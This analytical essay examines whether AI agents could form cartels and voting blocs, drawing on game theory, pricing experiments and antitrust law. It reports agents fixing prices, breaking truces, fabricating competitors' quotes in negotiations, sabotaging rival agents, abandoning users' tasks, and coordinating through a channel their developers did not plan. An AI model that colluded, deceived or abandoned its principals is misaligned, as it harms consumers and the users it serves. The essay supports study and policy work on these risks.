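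Buyers can also undo the advantage of fast reactions by buying rarely and in bulk. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which bought vaccines this way to break up collusion among the suppliers. The town's eighty roof buyers could do the same to a cartel of roofers by placing a single order instead of hiring one by one, which gives the roofers eighty chances to notice and punish a low bid. A roofer who underbid the cartel would then get the whole summer's work, and the others couldn't retaliate until the next large order.

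### When agents can't tell who cheated

The calculation assumes that everyone sees every price. This is nearly true when growers post their prices on a public board, but rivals can't see a discount offered privately to a regular customer. Stigler calculated how likely such discounts are to be discovered. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a grower who gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. He concluded that cartels hold up better against many small buyers than against a few large ones, because large buyers are worth a secret deal.

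Shoppers' agents could either strengthen or weaken a cartel of growers. If an agent shows one grower's discount to another and asks him to match it, the second grower learns that the first is undercutting the cartel. But if hundreds of shoppers' agents order together as one large buyer, a grower can offer them all a secret discount in a single message.

Stigler also noted that buyers often invent offers to get a better price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. A seller's agent that believed every such quote would start price wars against rivals that had not cut their prices.

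If a grower in a cartel can see only her own sales, she can't tell whether low sales mean that another member cheated or just that it rained. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can survive this uncertainty if its members compete for a fixed time whenever the market price falls below an agreed trigger, then return to the cartel's terms. In the model nobody ever cheats, and every member can work this out. Price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough, because cheating would be profitable if members ignored low prices.

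Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simple version with two sellers, who each see only their own sales. In any period there is a probability μ that no customers come at all. Even if the sellers punish every empty period with a permanent price war, they can collude only if

δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − μ)).

The threshold for δ is 0.5 if customers always come and 0.83 if μ is 40%. If μ is 50% or more, neither more patience nor faster reactions are enough, because δ can never exceed 1.

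Speed can even hurt a cartel when its members have poor information. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when interest rates are low and partners observe each other imperfectly, they have less scope to cooperate if they can change their actions more often or if news reaches them sooner. As a rough illustration of part of the reason, suppose a stall has 300 customers in a normal month and 200 if a rival is cheating. The difference is easy to see over a month, but in any one minute the stall probably has no customers in either case. An agent that started a price war after every empty minute would be in one almost all the time, while waiting a month to be sure would bring back a one-month lag.

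Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved that two sellers can't collude at all if the price depends only on their total supply, they can respond quickly, and evidence of cheating arrives continuously, without sudden jumps. In the version published in 2007, this holds even if the sellers can pay each other. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested a game of this kind in a laboratory, varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. Quick reactions normally help players collude, but they didn't help when price information was noisy.

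A cartel of agents therefore needs access to its members' accounts more than it needs fast messages. It might well get that access, since thirty agents could share complete sales records far more easily than thirty growers could share notebooks. A sale at $2.90 in those records would be a sudden jump of the kind that Sannikov and Skrzypacz's proof rules out. But a grower can still keep a sale off the record. Stigler observed that some cartels inspected their members' accounts, and that even this gave only limited assurance.

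### Promises that an agent can't break

A cartel doesn't need to punish cheating if its members can't cheat. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find, which would let them make commitments that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Suppose two growers meet at a fair that lasts one day. Each can hold her price at $3 or cut it, and her profit depends on what the other does:

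| | The other holds | The other cuts |
|---|---|---|
| She holds | $100 | $20 |
| She cuts | $150 | $60 |

Each grower does better by cutting its price, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and make $60 each, although they could have made $100 each by keeping their prices up. The fair lasts only one day, so neither can threaten to punish the other later.

Suppose each grower hands her pricing over to a short program that can read the other grower's program before it acts. Both growers submit the same program, which charges $3 if the other program is identical and cuts its price otherwise. The programs match, so both growers make $100. A grower who submitted anything else would make at most $60, because her opponent's program would cut its price, so neither has a reason to change. The two collude in a single encounter, without needing patience, reputation or a quick reaction.

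Such programs make collusion possible but don't guarantee it, because if both growers submit "always cut", neither gains by changing her program alone. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) shows more generally that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure alone, even if both players are free to make no commitment. These outcomes include very lopsided deals. For example, the growers could let a coin decide whether they both hold or only the second one holds while the first cuts. The first grower would then make $125 on average and the second $60, no more than she would have made without a deal.

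Tennenholtz's programs compare their texts letter by letter, so a stray space would break the agreement. Hadfield and Koh mention later work in which agents act on predictions of what other agents will do, which doesn't require matching text. A bigger obstacle is that today's agents run on language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can predict an agent's prices by reading them.

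The growers could try to solve this by giving control of their online shops to a short program that everyone can read, but a grower could still sell from her kitchen door. They could also each put down a $60 deposit, which a grower would lose if she sold below $3. The deposit is more than the $50 she gains by cheating. But somebody would still have to find out about the sale, so the growers would again face the problem of noisy information.

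Commitments don't make anyone join, either. If the growers' program holds the price only when all thirty have signed, one grower can prevent the cartel by refusing. If it needs only twenty-five, up to five growers can stay out, charge $2.99 and take most of the customers.

### What agents do in pricing experiments

Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been. Over many thousands of rounds, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish rivals that cut prices, even though they had no way to communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 agents set high prices after far fewer rounds, though they had asked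 the agents only to maximise profit.

Newer models collude with even less encouragement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Stigler considered dividing customers one of the best defences against secret discounts, since a seller who can't win anyone else's customers has little reason to undercut. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

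Collusion seems weaker among agents that differ from each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran repeated pricing games between agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but did not know how demand worked. The prompts made some agents patient, by asking for long-term profit, and others short-sighted.

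| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

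A short-sighted agent can't credibly threaten to punish anyone later, and an agent that lacks its rival's past prices can't reliably detect a price cut. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs fail to collude with language models because they can't interpret the models' signals. A difference in size between language models did little to disrupt collusion, since the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

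The results for three to five sellers are hard to reconcile with the table of reaction times, which implies that five patient sellers could collude easily, or with Anthropic's results for groups of up to eight agents. Anthropic used newer models and let them talk in some runs, and either could explain the difference between the two experiments. Anthropic also doesn't report how far its agents raised prices, so the results may differ less than they seem to.

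It is unclear how well the anti-collusion prompts the CMA suggests would work. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to, but Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions.

### Do the agents keep their agreements?

Some agents break a deal almost as soon as they make it. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street for a year. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Each agent paid $1.50 a bottle, so the cut cost Sol one cent of its 65-cent margin and made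 its machine the cheapest on the street.

According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but it later moved towards similar schemes. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026), so its rivals evidently did not punish it enough to make cheating ruinous.

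Models from the same developer can differ a good deal in how often they form cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. When Anthropic had copies of one model play a repeated game with the same temptation as the growers' fair, and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then all cheated at the same time, which left them with much less than they could have had. Agents that think alike may both form and wreck cartels easily.

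High prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel, because agents may charge too much out of habit or confusion. To test for enforcement, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next move in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the full cut also drops to 1.63. Even a rival that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

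Q-learning programs passed the test easily, cutting their prices by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. But Tran and Yu found punishment in only one of nine set-ups in which language models set prices without special training. In that set-up, GPT-5.2 matched cuts in full on average, though only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like results. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Models other than GPT-5.2 charged high prices because they followed crude rules, and some changed their markup over the competitive price when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten.

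Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high profits. A model that trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. A model that trained against a rival that copied its prices learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Only a model whose training rival kept cheating learned to match price cuts, and pairs of such models enforced high prices in four of nine training runs. Even then, a seller could gain by cutting its price by up to 5%. No model learned to respond with a longer price war, which would have deterred the cheater and been profitable, because the models hardly ever tried one.

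These results should reassure buyers a little. If nobody enforces a high price, one seller can bring it down by undercutting the others, and Sol did so at once. But the models Tran and Yu trained were tiny by current standards. Even without encountering a price war in training, a stronger model might work out that one would be profitable.

### Alliances that want more than a high price

The experiments involve a handful of sellers who each choose one number, but an alliance of personal agents could have hundreds of members whose principals want different things. One grower may be saving for retirement while another plans to leave in September, and the results on patience suggest that such differences would weaken their cartel. Sharing a provider would have the opposite effect because it would make the agents more alike. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could profit by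 selling agents that are good at keeping prices high together, and the growers would have a strong reason to buy them.

Human approval matters more because people can refuse than because it slows agents down. The delay alone would not necessarily keep alliances small. People in the Healdsburg trial took a median of 20 hours to approve an introduction. If a cartel took that long to react to cheating, the formula would still allow about 8,760 members, almost nine times the population of the town.

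Voting alliances don't face one of the main checks on cartels, which is new competition. High tomato prices attract new sellers, but nobody can add new votes to the town's elections. The water bloc is still vulnerable, because the 499 outsiders can offer two of its members a better deal. Faster agents would help the outsiders make that offer as much as they would help the bloc form.

Binding commitments would remove this weakness. If the water pledge can't be withdrawn until the end of summer, the two members can't accept even a generous offer from the outsiders. The bloc then behaves like a merged agent on this question but not on others. The outcome may also depend on which pledge reaches 501 signatures first. A principal who wants to think about it overnight could end up on the losing side, so people would feel pressure to let their agents sign at once.

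None of the pricing experiments tested anything like this. The closest evidence comes from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which three agents had to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first they sabotaged each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, and in several the agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version. The losers kept to that agreement, handing the software over to the winner and giving up on the tasks their own users had given them.

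## Which joint commitments could be banned, and would the ban hold?

If the water bloc depends on a pledge that nobody can withdraw, an obvious remedy is to ban such pledges. Lawmakers could either tell courts not to enforce them or punish the people who make them. These remedies work very differently when the agreement is a program that enforces itself.

### Refusing to enforce, and punishing

English courts long dealt with agreements that unreasonably restrained trade mainly by refusing to enforce them, and the members had usually committed no offence. In *Mogul Steamship v. McGregor* (1892), shipowners in the China tea trade had given rebates to merchants who shipped only with them, and had sent extra ships to undercut an outsider. The outsider sued and lost. The shipowners probably couldn't have enforced their agreement against each other, but the House of Lords held that this gave the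 outsider no claim against them. In the US, the Sherman Act had already made such agreements a crime. In the EU, Article 101 now makes a prohibited agreement automatically void, and the European Commission can also fine the members.

Refusing to enforce a cartel's contract takes little effort, because nobody has to look for cartels. Suppose the thirty growers sign a contract under which anyone who sells tomatoes below $3 owes the others $1,000. If a grower cuts her price and won't pay, the others have to sue her, and the court rejects their claim. The growers know this when they sign, so the contract gives them little protection against cheating.

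This only works because the growers need a court. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, considered cartels that don't need one. A *smart contract* is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single user can easily alter. Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements. Cartels have mostly had to play non-cooperative games because courts won't enforce their agreements. Schrepel argues that smart contracts can bind the members instead, so they have less need to threaten each other with price wars.

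In one of Schrepel's scenarios, four companies each pay ten tokens into a common pot, and a program redistributes the tokens according to how well each company keeps to the cartel's terms. In another, a program expels any member that sells 20% below the agreed price for more than a week.

A court's refusal to get involved could even help a cartel like this. Suppose a grower sells at $2.90 and the program divides her deposit among the other twenty-nine. She would need a court to get her money back, and if the judge won't help anyone who took part in an unlawful bargain, the other growers keep it.

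A legislature could fix this by giving cheaters a right to recover their deposits from the other members. The EU's Court of Justice recognized a more limited right of this kind in *Courage v. Crehan* (2001), which allows a party to an anti-competitive contract to claim damages unless it was significantly responsible for the restriction. A grower who helped write the program would probably fail that test, so the right would have to be broader for agents. The right would also be useless if she couldn't find out who had her money.

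Punishment is the more promising remedy for agreements that enforce themselves, because it doesn't depend on the parties needing a court. But a conviction may not end the agreement. Schrepel notes that even if an authority identifies the members of a cartel on a public blockchain, it may be unable to have the cartel's data deleted, and the companies might continue to benefit from it.

He also describes several weaknesses of these cartels. Their programs can't adapt to unforeseen events, and members who leave part of the deal to ordinary contracts lose some of the certainty they wanted. Prices remain visible to outsiders. Cartels that have had to punish a member also tend to be less stable than others. AI agents might overcome the rigidity, since they could renegotiate within seconds if frost destroyed half the tomatoes, but a contract that is easy to renegotiate is also less binding.

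### Letting members leave

The rules could ban *no-exit clauses*, which stop members from leaving a coalition. Without such a clause, the 499 outsiders could again tempt two members of the water bloc with a better offer, and a resident who regretted her agent's signature could withdraw it.

But the ban would also apply to the roof buyers. Suppose a roofer offers all eighty of them a roof for $9,000 instead of $10,000 and spends $200,000 on tiles. If half the buyers then leave, he has $100,000 of tiles that he may not be able to use. He would be foolish to offer the discount unless the buyers were bound in some way.

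A compromise would be to let members leave if they compensate the people they let down. A roof buyer who left would owe the roofer up to $2,500 for her share of the tiles. But if one member left a water bloc of exactly 501, the bloc would lose its majority. If the town then went back to equal shares, the other 500 members would each lose almost one unit a day, or about 498 units a day in total. No resident could pay for that, so she would be no freer to leave than under a no-exit clause.

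The rule could instead cover only money that others had already spent because they relied on her promise. Contract lawyers call this *reliance* damages, as opposed to *expectation* damages, which cover the gains people hoped for. The roof buyer would still pay for her tiles, but the water bloc's members could leave for free because they have spent nothing. The bloc might respond by spending a lot early, say on a private canal, but that would at least make the bloc more expensive to form.

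Another approach is to regulate the agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) proposes working out which kinds of commitments AI systems should be allowed to make, and designing agents that can renegotiate them fairly. It also points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people who want to make them a reason to give up control to an agent. If the law gave every principal a permanent right to overrule her agent, and agents obeyed, no agent could make an unbreakable promise on her behalf. The roofer would then need some other assurance, such as a deposit.

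### Opening the membership

A coalition can be exclusive by forbidding its members to join other coalitions or by refusing to admit outsiders. The water bloc would probably want to do both. It would refuse outsiders because every new member reduces the others' share.

If the law required the bloc to admit anyone on equal terms, the other 499 residents would join at once, and everyone would be back to one unit. An open-membership rule would therefore defeat the pledge completely, even if members couldn't leave. *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) is a precedent. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, had bylaws that helped members keep their local competitors from joining, and the US Supreme Court held that these bylaws violated the Sherman Act.

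The same open-membership rule would not weaken the growers' cartel and might strengthen it. A cartel wants every seller to join, because any who stay out can undercut it. Open membership helps when a coalition divides a fixed prize among its members, but not when they make their money from customers.

A ban on turning people away would also hurt some useful groups, such as buying clubs, which have to be able to reject people who don't pay. A ban on rules that stop members from joining a second group would cause trouble too, because a resident could join two groups of roof buyers, and two roofers would each order tiles for her house.

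### Threats against outsiders

Under a *pooled retaliation* agreement, members promise to act together against anyone who defies them. For example, the 501 agents might refuse to buy from any grower who sells to the other 499 residents. A grower who depends on the 501 for half her sales might well stop selling to the 499.

A grower threatened with a boycott could normally doubt the threat, because residents who boycott the cheapest grower have to pay more for tomatoes. If their agents are bound to carry out the boycott, she no longer has that reason for doubt. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments also make credible threats, and therefore extortion, possible. If everyone believes the threat, the bloc gets what it wants without ever having to boycott her and pay the higher prices.

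Agents bound to retaliate can also do so by mistake. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system for guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It was meant to deter an attack, but once triggered it would have been very hard to stop. A bloc of agents would have the same problem, with far less damage, if it misread a late delivery as a hostile act and nobody could call off the response.

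A ban on pooled retaliation would prohibit strikes and boycotts of, for example, a roofer who takes deposits and disappears. US courts have allowed some organised refusals to deal and forbidden others. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a large store could not lawfully combine with appliance makers to cut off supplies to a small competitor. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it held that the US constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county demanding racial equality. The courts could distinguish these cases because they knew who was boycotting whom and why. A filter that checked agents' contracts for threats to stop trading would lack that information.

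### Pledges against rival alliances

Members might also promise to prevent any other alliance from forming. The water bloc could refuse to trade with residents who join one, or outbid every offer the outsiders make to a wavering member. This promise seems the best candidate for a ban. A majority whose members remain separate has to worry about new alliances, and the promise is meant to remove that worry.

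Some agreements that shut out rival alliances are useful. Under US labour law, when a majority of employees in a workplace unit choose a union, it bargains for all of them, and the employer may not negotiate with a rival union. Without that rule, the employer could play two weak unions off against each other. A town that forbids private armies also shuts out rival alliances. Residents who agree to break up any coalition above a certain size do the same, which is awkward because their agreement is itself an anti-cartel rule.

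### What counts as collusion?

A list of banned clauses is easy to evade. The water bloc could delete its promise to punish outsiders, and its agents could go on punishing them. Lawmakers might therefore prefer to ban collusion in general, but they would have to define it.

People interested in AI safety argued online in 2026 about the definition of collusion, after OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board that their developers hadn't planned. Some defined it as a secret agreement. One objected to describing the agents as colluding, because a report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found little sign that they were hiding from humans.

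A secrecy test would work badly in the town. It would miss the growers' minimum price if they published it on a noticeboard, and it would miss the water pledge, which has to circulate openly to attract signatures, yet it would treat two agents planning a surprise party as colluding. Secrecy is a sensible warning sign while humans can still stop whatever they discover, because agents then have to hide anything humans would object to, but a bloc with a majority of the votes has much less need to hide its plans.

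Defining collusion as cooperation that harms third parties would cover the growers and the water bloc. It would also cover the roof buyers, who harm the roofers by paying less, and two friends improving a business plan together, whose work harms the business's competitors. The definition therefore needs a baseline for what outsiders are entitled to. Most people would probably say that a resident is entitled to some water and that a roofer isn't entitled to $10,000 per roof, but that judgment doesn't follow from the meaning of "harm".

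An economist might avoid the question of entitlement by adding up everyone's gains and losses. The roof buyers pass this test if their joint order saves the roofer time and materials. The growers fail it, because some shoppers now go without tomatoes even though they would have paid more than the tomatoes cost to grow. But the water pledge leaves the total at 1,000 units and only changes who gets them. If a unit is worth the same to everyone, the pledge doesn't fail the test, even though 499 people get no water.

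Hammond and colleagues define collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They prefer this to the usual meaning, secretive cooperation at others' expense, partly because it can be hard to say that a simple AI system intended to collude and because existing law may not cover everything AI systems do together. Their definition works well for a company that runs all the agents and knows what it wants from them. In the town, however, 501 residents want the water pledge and 499 don't. If the town decides by majority vote which cooperation is unwanted, the bloc also wins that vote, and the pledge doesn't count as collusion.

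A harm test therefore seems the best of these options, provided the town first fixes a few entitlements that a simple majority can't take away. Banned clauses could then serve as presumptions of harm, so an enforcer would treat a pledge against rival alliances as harmful unless the coalition's members showed otherwise.

A ban on commitments would still miss agents that cooperate because they are alike. Hammond and colleagues explain that an agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that both will make the same choice, so it does better by cooperating. Current agents don't reliably behave this way, as Anthropic's repeated game between copies showed. If future agents do, they will need no promise to cooperate, and lawmakers will have no agreement to ban.

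### Making promises impossible to prove

A town can make a promise worthless without forbidding it, by ensuring that nobody can prove they kept it. The secret ballot does this to promises to sell votes. Suppose a landowner wants to drain the reservoir onto his fields and pays 501 residents $20 each for their votes. They can take the money and vote against him, and he won't know which of them did.

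Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) lists three reasons why vote markets usually fail: buying votes is generally a crime, the buyer can't check how people voted, and the seller can't be sure of being paid. It argues that blockchain voting removes these obstacles. A smart contract can check a public record of votes and pay each seller automatically. A "dark DAO" is a vote-buying cartel that runs on software and can hide even how many members it has.

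Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discussed the problem in his 2019 essay *On Collusion*. He wanted online voters to be unable to prove how they had voted, and soon afterwards he outlined a system for this. Each voter signs her votes with a digital key, encrypts them and sends them to an operator. She can secretly replace her key, after which votes signed with the old one don't count. She can therefore show a briber a genuine-looking vote that the operator will ignore.

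The operator has to publish a mathematical proof that it counted correctly, so it can't falsify the result. But it knows how everyone voted, and bribery would work again if it sold that information. The town would therefore have to trust the operator not to sell it.

Unlike a person in a voting booth, a personal agent might be able to prove how it is about to vote. If it runs on hardware that certifies which program is running, it could show a briber its instructions before it votes. The briber would then know the vote despite the secret ballot. To prevent this, the town would have to keep agents from revealing their instructions, or require people to cast their own votes. The provider behind 464 of the residents' agents might also be able to read those agents' instructions.

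Secret voting would do little to stop the water pledge. The landowner pays voters $20 to support something that hurts them, so they have a reason to take the money and vote against it. The pledge's signatories gain if the measure passes, so they want to vote for it whether or not anyone checks.

Preventing people from proving that they kept a promise has drawbacks outside elections too. A grower who can't prove what she charged is a poor cartel member, but she also can't prove to an enforcer that she has left the cartel. People also often benefit from such proof, as when an agent shows a patient that it has deleted her medical records.

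In a later essay, *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Buterin relied less on secrecy alone. He argued that colluders often behave as independent people would, so a designer should look at their incentives rather than their actions. He also valued decentralisation because conspirators in a large, scattered group have more trouble agreeing, may object on moral grounds, and can betray each other. Personal agents would make agreement easier, and whether they would object on moral grounds presumably depends on who trains them.

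### Who would trust a majority?

Buterin also pointed out in *Coordination, Good and Bad* that many games have no stable outcome once players can form coalitions. The reservoir case is one of them, as long as the outsiders keep their votes.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models a harsher setting. A coalition with more than half the power can expel everyone else, and those it expels never regain any power. The remaining members can then do the same to each other. The final group divides a fixed prize in proportion to its members' power, so everyone wants to be in that group and wants it to be as weak as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise, even to stop expelling people.

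A group survives in this model only if no subgroup has both the power to expel the rest and the ability to survive by itself. Suppose three landowners have 3, 4 and 5 votes. Any two could expel the third, but the one with more votes would then expel the other. The weaker one therefore refuses to join in the first expulsion, and all three stay.

If a landowner with 10 votes joins the other three, they can expel her with their combined 12 of the 22 votes, and they know that they can survive as a group. None of them would trust her as an ally, because in a coalition with one or two of them she would have more than half the votes and could expel her partners. She therefore can't prevent her expulsion, and she loses everything.

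The player with 10 votes would be safe if she could make a binding commitment to share the prize with the landowner who has 3 votes, because together they would have 13 votes and could expel the others. A ban on binding commitments therefore hurts her most, which is encouraging if the ban is meant to prevent domination.

When the members have nearly equal power, the stable sizes follow a pattern:

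| Members | What happens | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is nobody to expel | Yes |
| 2 | The slightly stronger member expels the other | No |
| 3 | Any pair could win, but no pair would survive | Yes |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Three members can win and would survive | No |
| 7 | Winning takes at least four members, and no group of 4, 5 or 6 would survive | Yes |

If a group of k members is stable, the next stable size is 2k + 1, the smallest group in which no k members have a majority of the power. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. A group of six is not stable because the slightly stronger three members have just over half the power and win against the other three.

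One person, one vote makes everybody exactly equal, so the result depends on what happens in a tie. If half the votes are enough to expel the other half, the stable sizes are still 1, 3, 7 and 15. If expulsion takes more than half the votes, neither member of a pair can expel the other, so a pair is stable. A group of three is then unstable, because two members can expel the third and remain stable as a pair. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, doubling each time.

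To apply this to the town, suppose winning takes more than half the votes and losers also lose their vote on all later questions about the reservoir. A water bloc of 501 would not last, because 256 of its members could expel the other 245 and take almost four units each. Those 256 would be safe from further expulsions. A resident who understood this would hesitate to sign, since she might be one of the 245. The smallest majority that would survive has 512 members.

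If members can bind themselves not to expel each other, a ruling group of 501 can stay together. A ban on binding commitments would increase the group to 512, so eleven more people would get water and the other 488 would still get none.

In a town of 1,024, the same ban would protect everyone. A majority would need at least 513 members, but 512 of them could expel the last one and survive, so nobody would want to be the 513th unless the others could commit to keeping her. It would be unwise to rely on this protection, because 24 extra residents shouldn't decide whether nearly half the town goes thirsty. Small inequalities in power can also change which group sizes are stable. A group of 511 is stable when its members have nearly equal power, but if 255 of them are each about 0.4% stronger than the rest, they can expel the other 256.

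In the model, a complete ban on binding commitments would also undermine agreements that protect everyone. All 1,000 residents might want to guarantee each other one unit of water a day, but without binding commitments that agreement isn't stable either, because 512 of them could break it and survive. A ban would have to exempt agreements that include everyone on equal terms, or the town couldn't bind itself to a constitution that protects its water.

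## If agreements are banned, will agents merge instead?

Agents banned from making agreements with each other could merge into a single agent, leaving no separate parties to make an agreement. Competition law has had this problem since the 1890s, because it treats a decision made within one firm differently from the same decision made by two firms together.

### Why one firm can't conspire with itself

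In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns can't conspire with each other, because both are under the same control. Copperweld had bought a steel tubing business called Regal and ran it as a wholly owned subsidiary. When Regal's former president set up a competing firm, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that was going to build his tubing mill, and the company cancelled the order. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and the damages came to about $7.5 million after tripling. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment.

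The Court reasoned that an agreement between rivals removes independent decision-makers from the market, whereas an order within a company removes none. It conceded that this leaves a gap, because one large firm can do just as much harm as two conspirators, but section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to it only if it monopolises a market or threatens to. The Court relied partly on merger law to fill the gap, since the government can challenge the purchase that created the large firm.

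The Court limited this *single-entity doctrine* in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010). The 32 National Football League teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to make hats with those logos. American Needle lost its licence and sued. The teams argued that they acted as one entity when licensing logos, but all nine justices disagreed. Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* explains that the Court looks at how the parties actually operate. If competitors control a company, it can be a "vehicle for ongoing concerted activity" even though it is legally one entity. The US government had suggested a more lenient test for ventures whose members have "effectively merged" part of their operations, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Court found it unnecessary to adopt one.

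Suppose the thirty growers replace their agents with a single agent that sells everyone's tomatoes at $3. They still own thirty separate farms, so a US court would probably treat the shared agent like the NFL's licensing company and find an agreement among the growers (unless they had formed a farm cooperative). But a new law that banned only agreements *between agents* would not cover this arrangement, because there is just one agent, and so it would reward agents for merging. To avoid that, the law would have to be based on whether the people behind the agent still have separate interests.

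### The merger wave of 1895 to 1904

The early years of the Sherman Act are the best-known test of whether a ban on cartels leads to mergers. In 1895 the Supreme Court allowed the Sugar Trust to keep refineries it had bought. In 1897 and 1898 it ruled against two railroad cartels, and a federal appeals court ruled that six iron pipe makers had illegally fixed prices. Many lawyers concluded that competitors could no longer fix prices but could still merge. The trade journal *Iron Age* remarked that the pipe decision seemed bound to "drive them to actual consolidation", and by 1899 the pipe makers had merged.

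A large part of American industry merged in the late 1890s. Mergers absorbed 69 manufacturing and mining firms in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899, according to *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984). *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (Lamoreaux, 1985) counts four consolidations of competing firms in 1895 and 63 in 1899. There were only three in 1904, when the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of a railroad holding company and showed that mergers were no longer safe.

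Nearly 160 consolidations absorbed about 1,800 firms. *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) cites Lamoreaux's figures for the 93 consolidations whose market shares she could trace. Of these, 72 controlled at least 40% of their market and 42 at least 70%.

Bittlingmayer argues that the ban on cartels helped cause the wave. He says firms that wanted a monopoly hadn't merged long before, even though a merged firm can't cheat on itself, because merging has drawbacks such as clumsier management. Suppose a cartel adds $3,000 a day to the growers' profits while it lasts, but collapses half the time, so the average gain is $1,500. A merger would bring in the $3,000 reliably. If merging costs less than $1,500 a day in lost efficiency, the growers will merge whether or not cartels are legal, and if it costs more than $3,000, they never will. Between those amounts, they prefer a cartel while it is legal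 and merge once it is banned.

The timing fits Bittlingmayer's argument, since mergers increased within a quarter or two of the main court rulings. But the federal government brought only seven cases against agreements among competitors from 1895 to 1899, which seems too few to frighten hundreds of cartels. Britain also had a merger wave at about the same time, although its courts merely refused to enforce most cartel agreements. Bittlingmayer acknowledges both problems, but points out that the American wave was sharper than Britain's and involved about 17 times as much capital.

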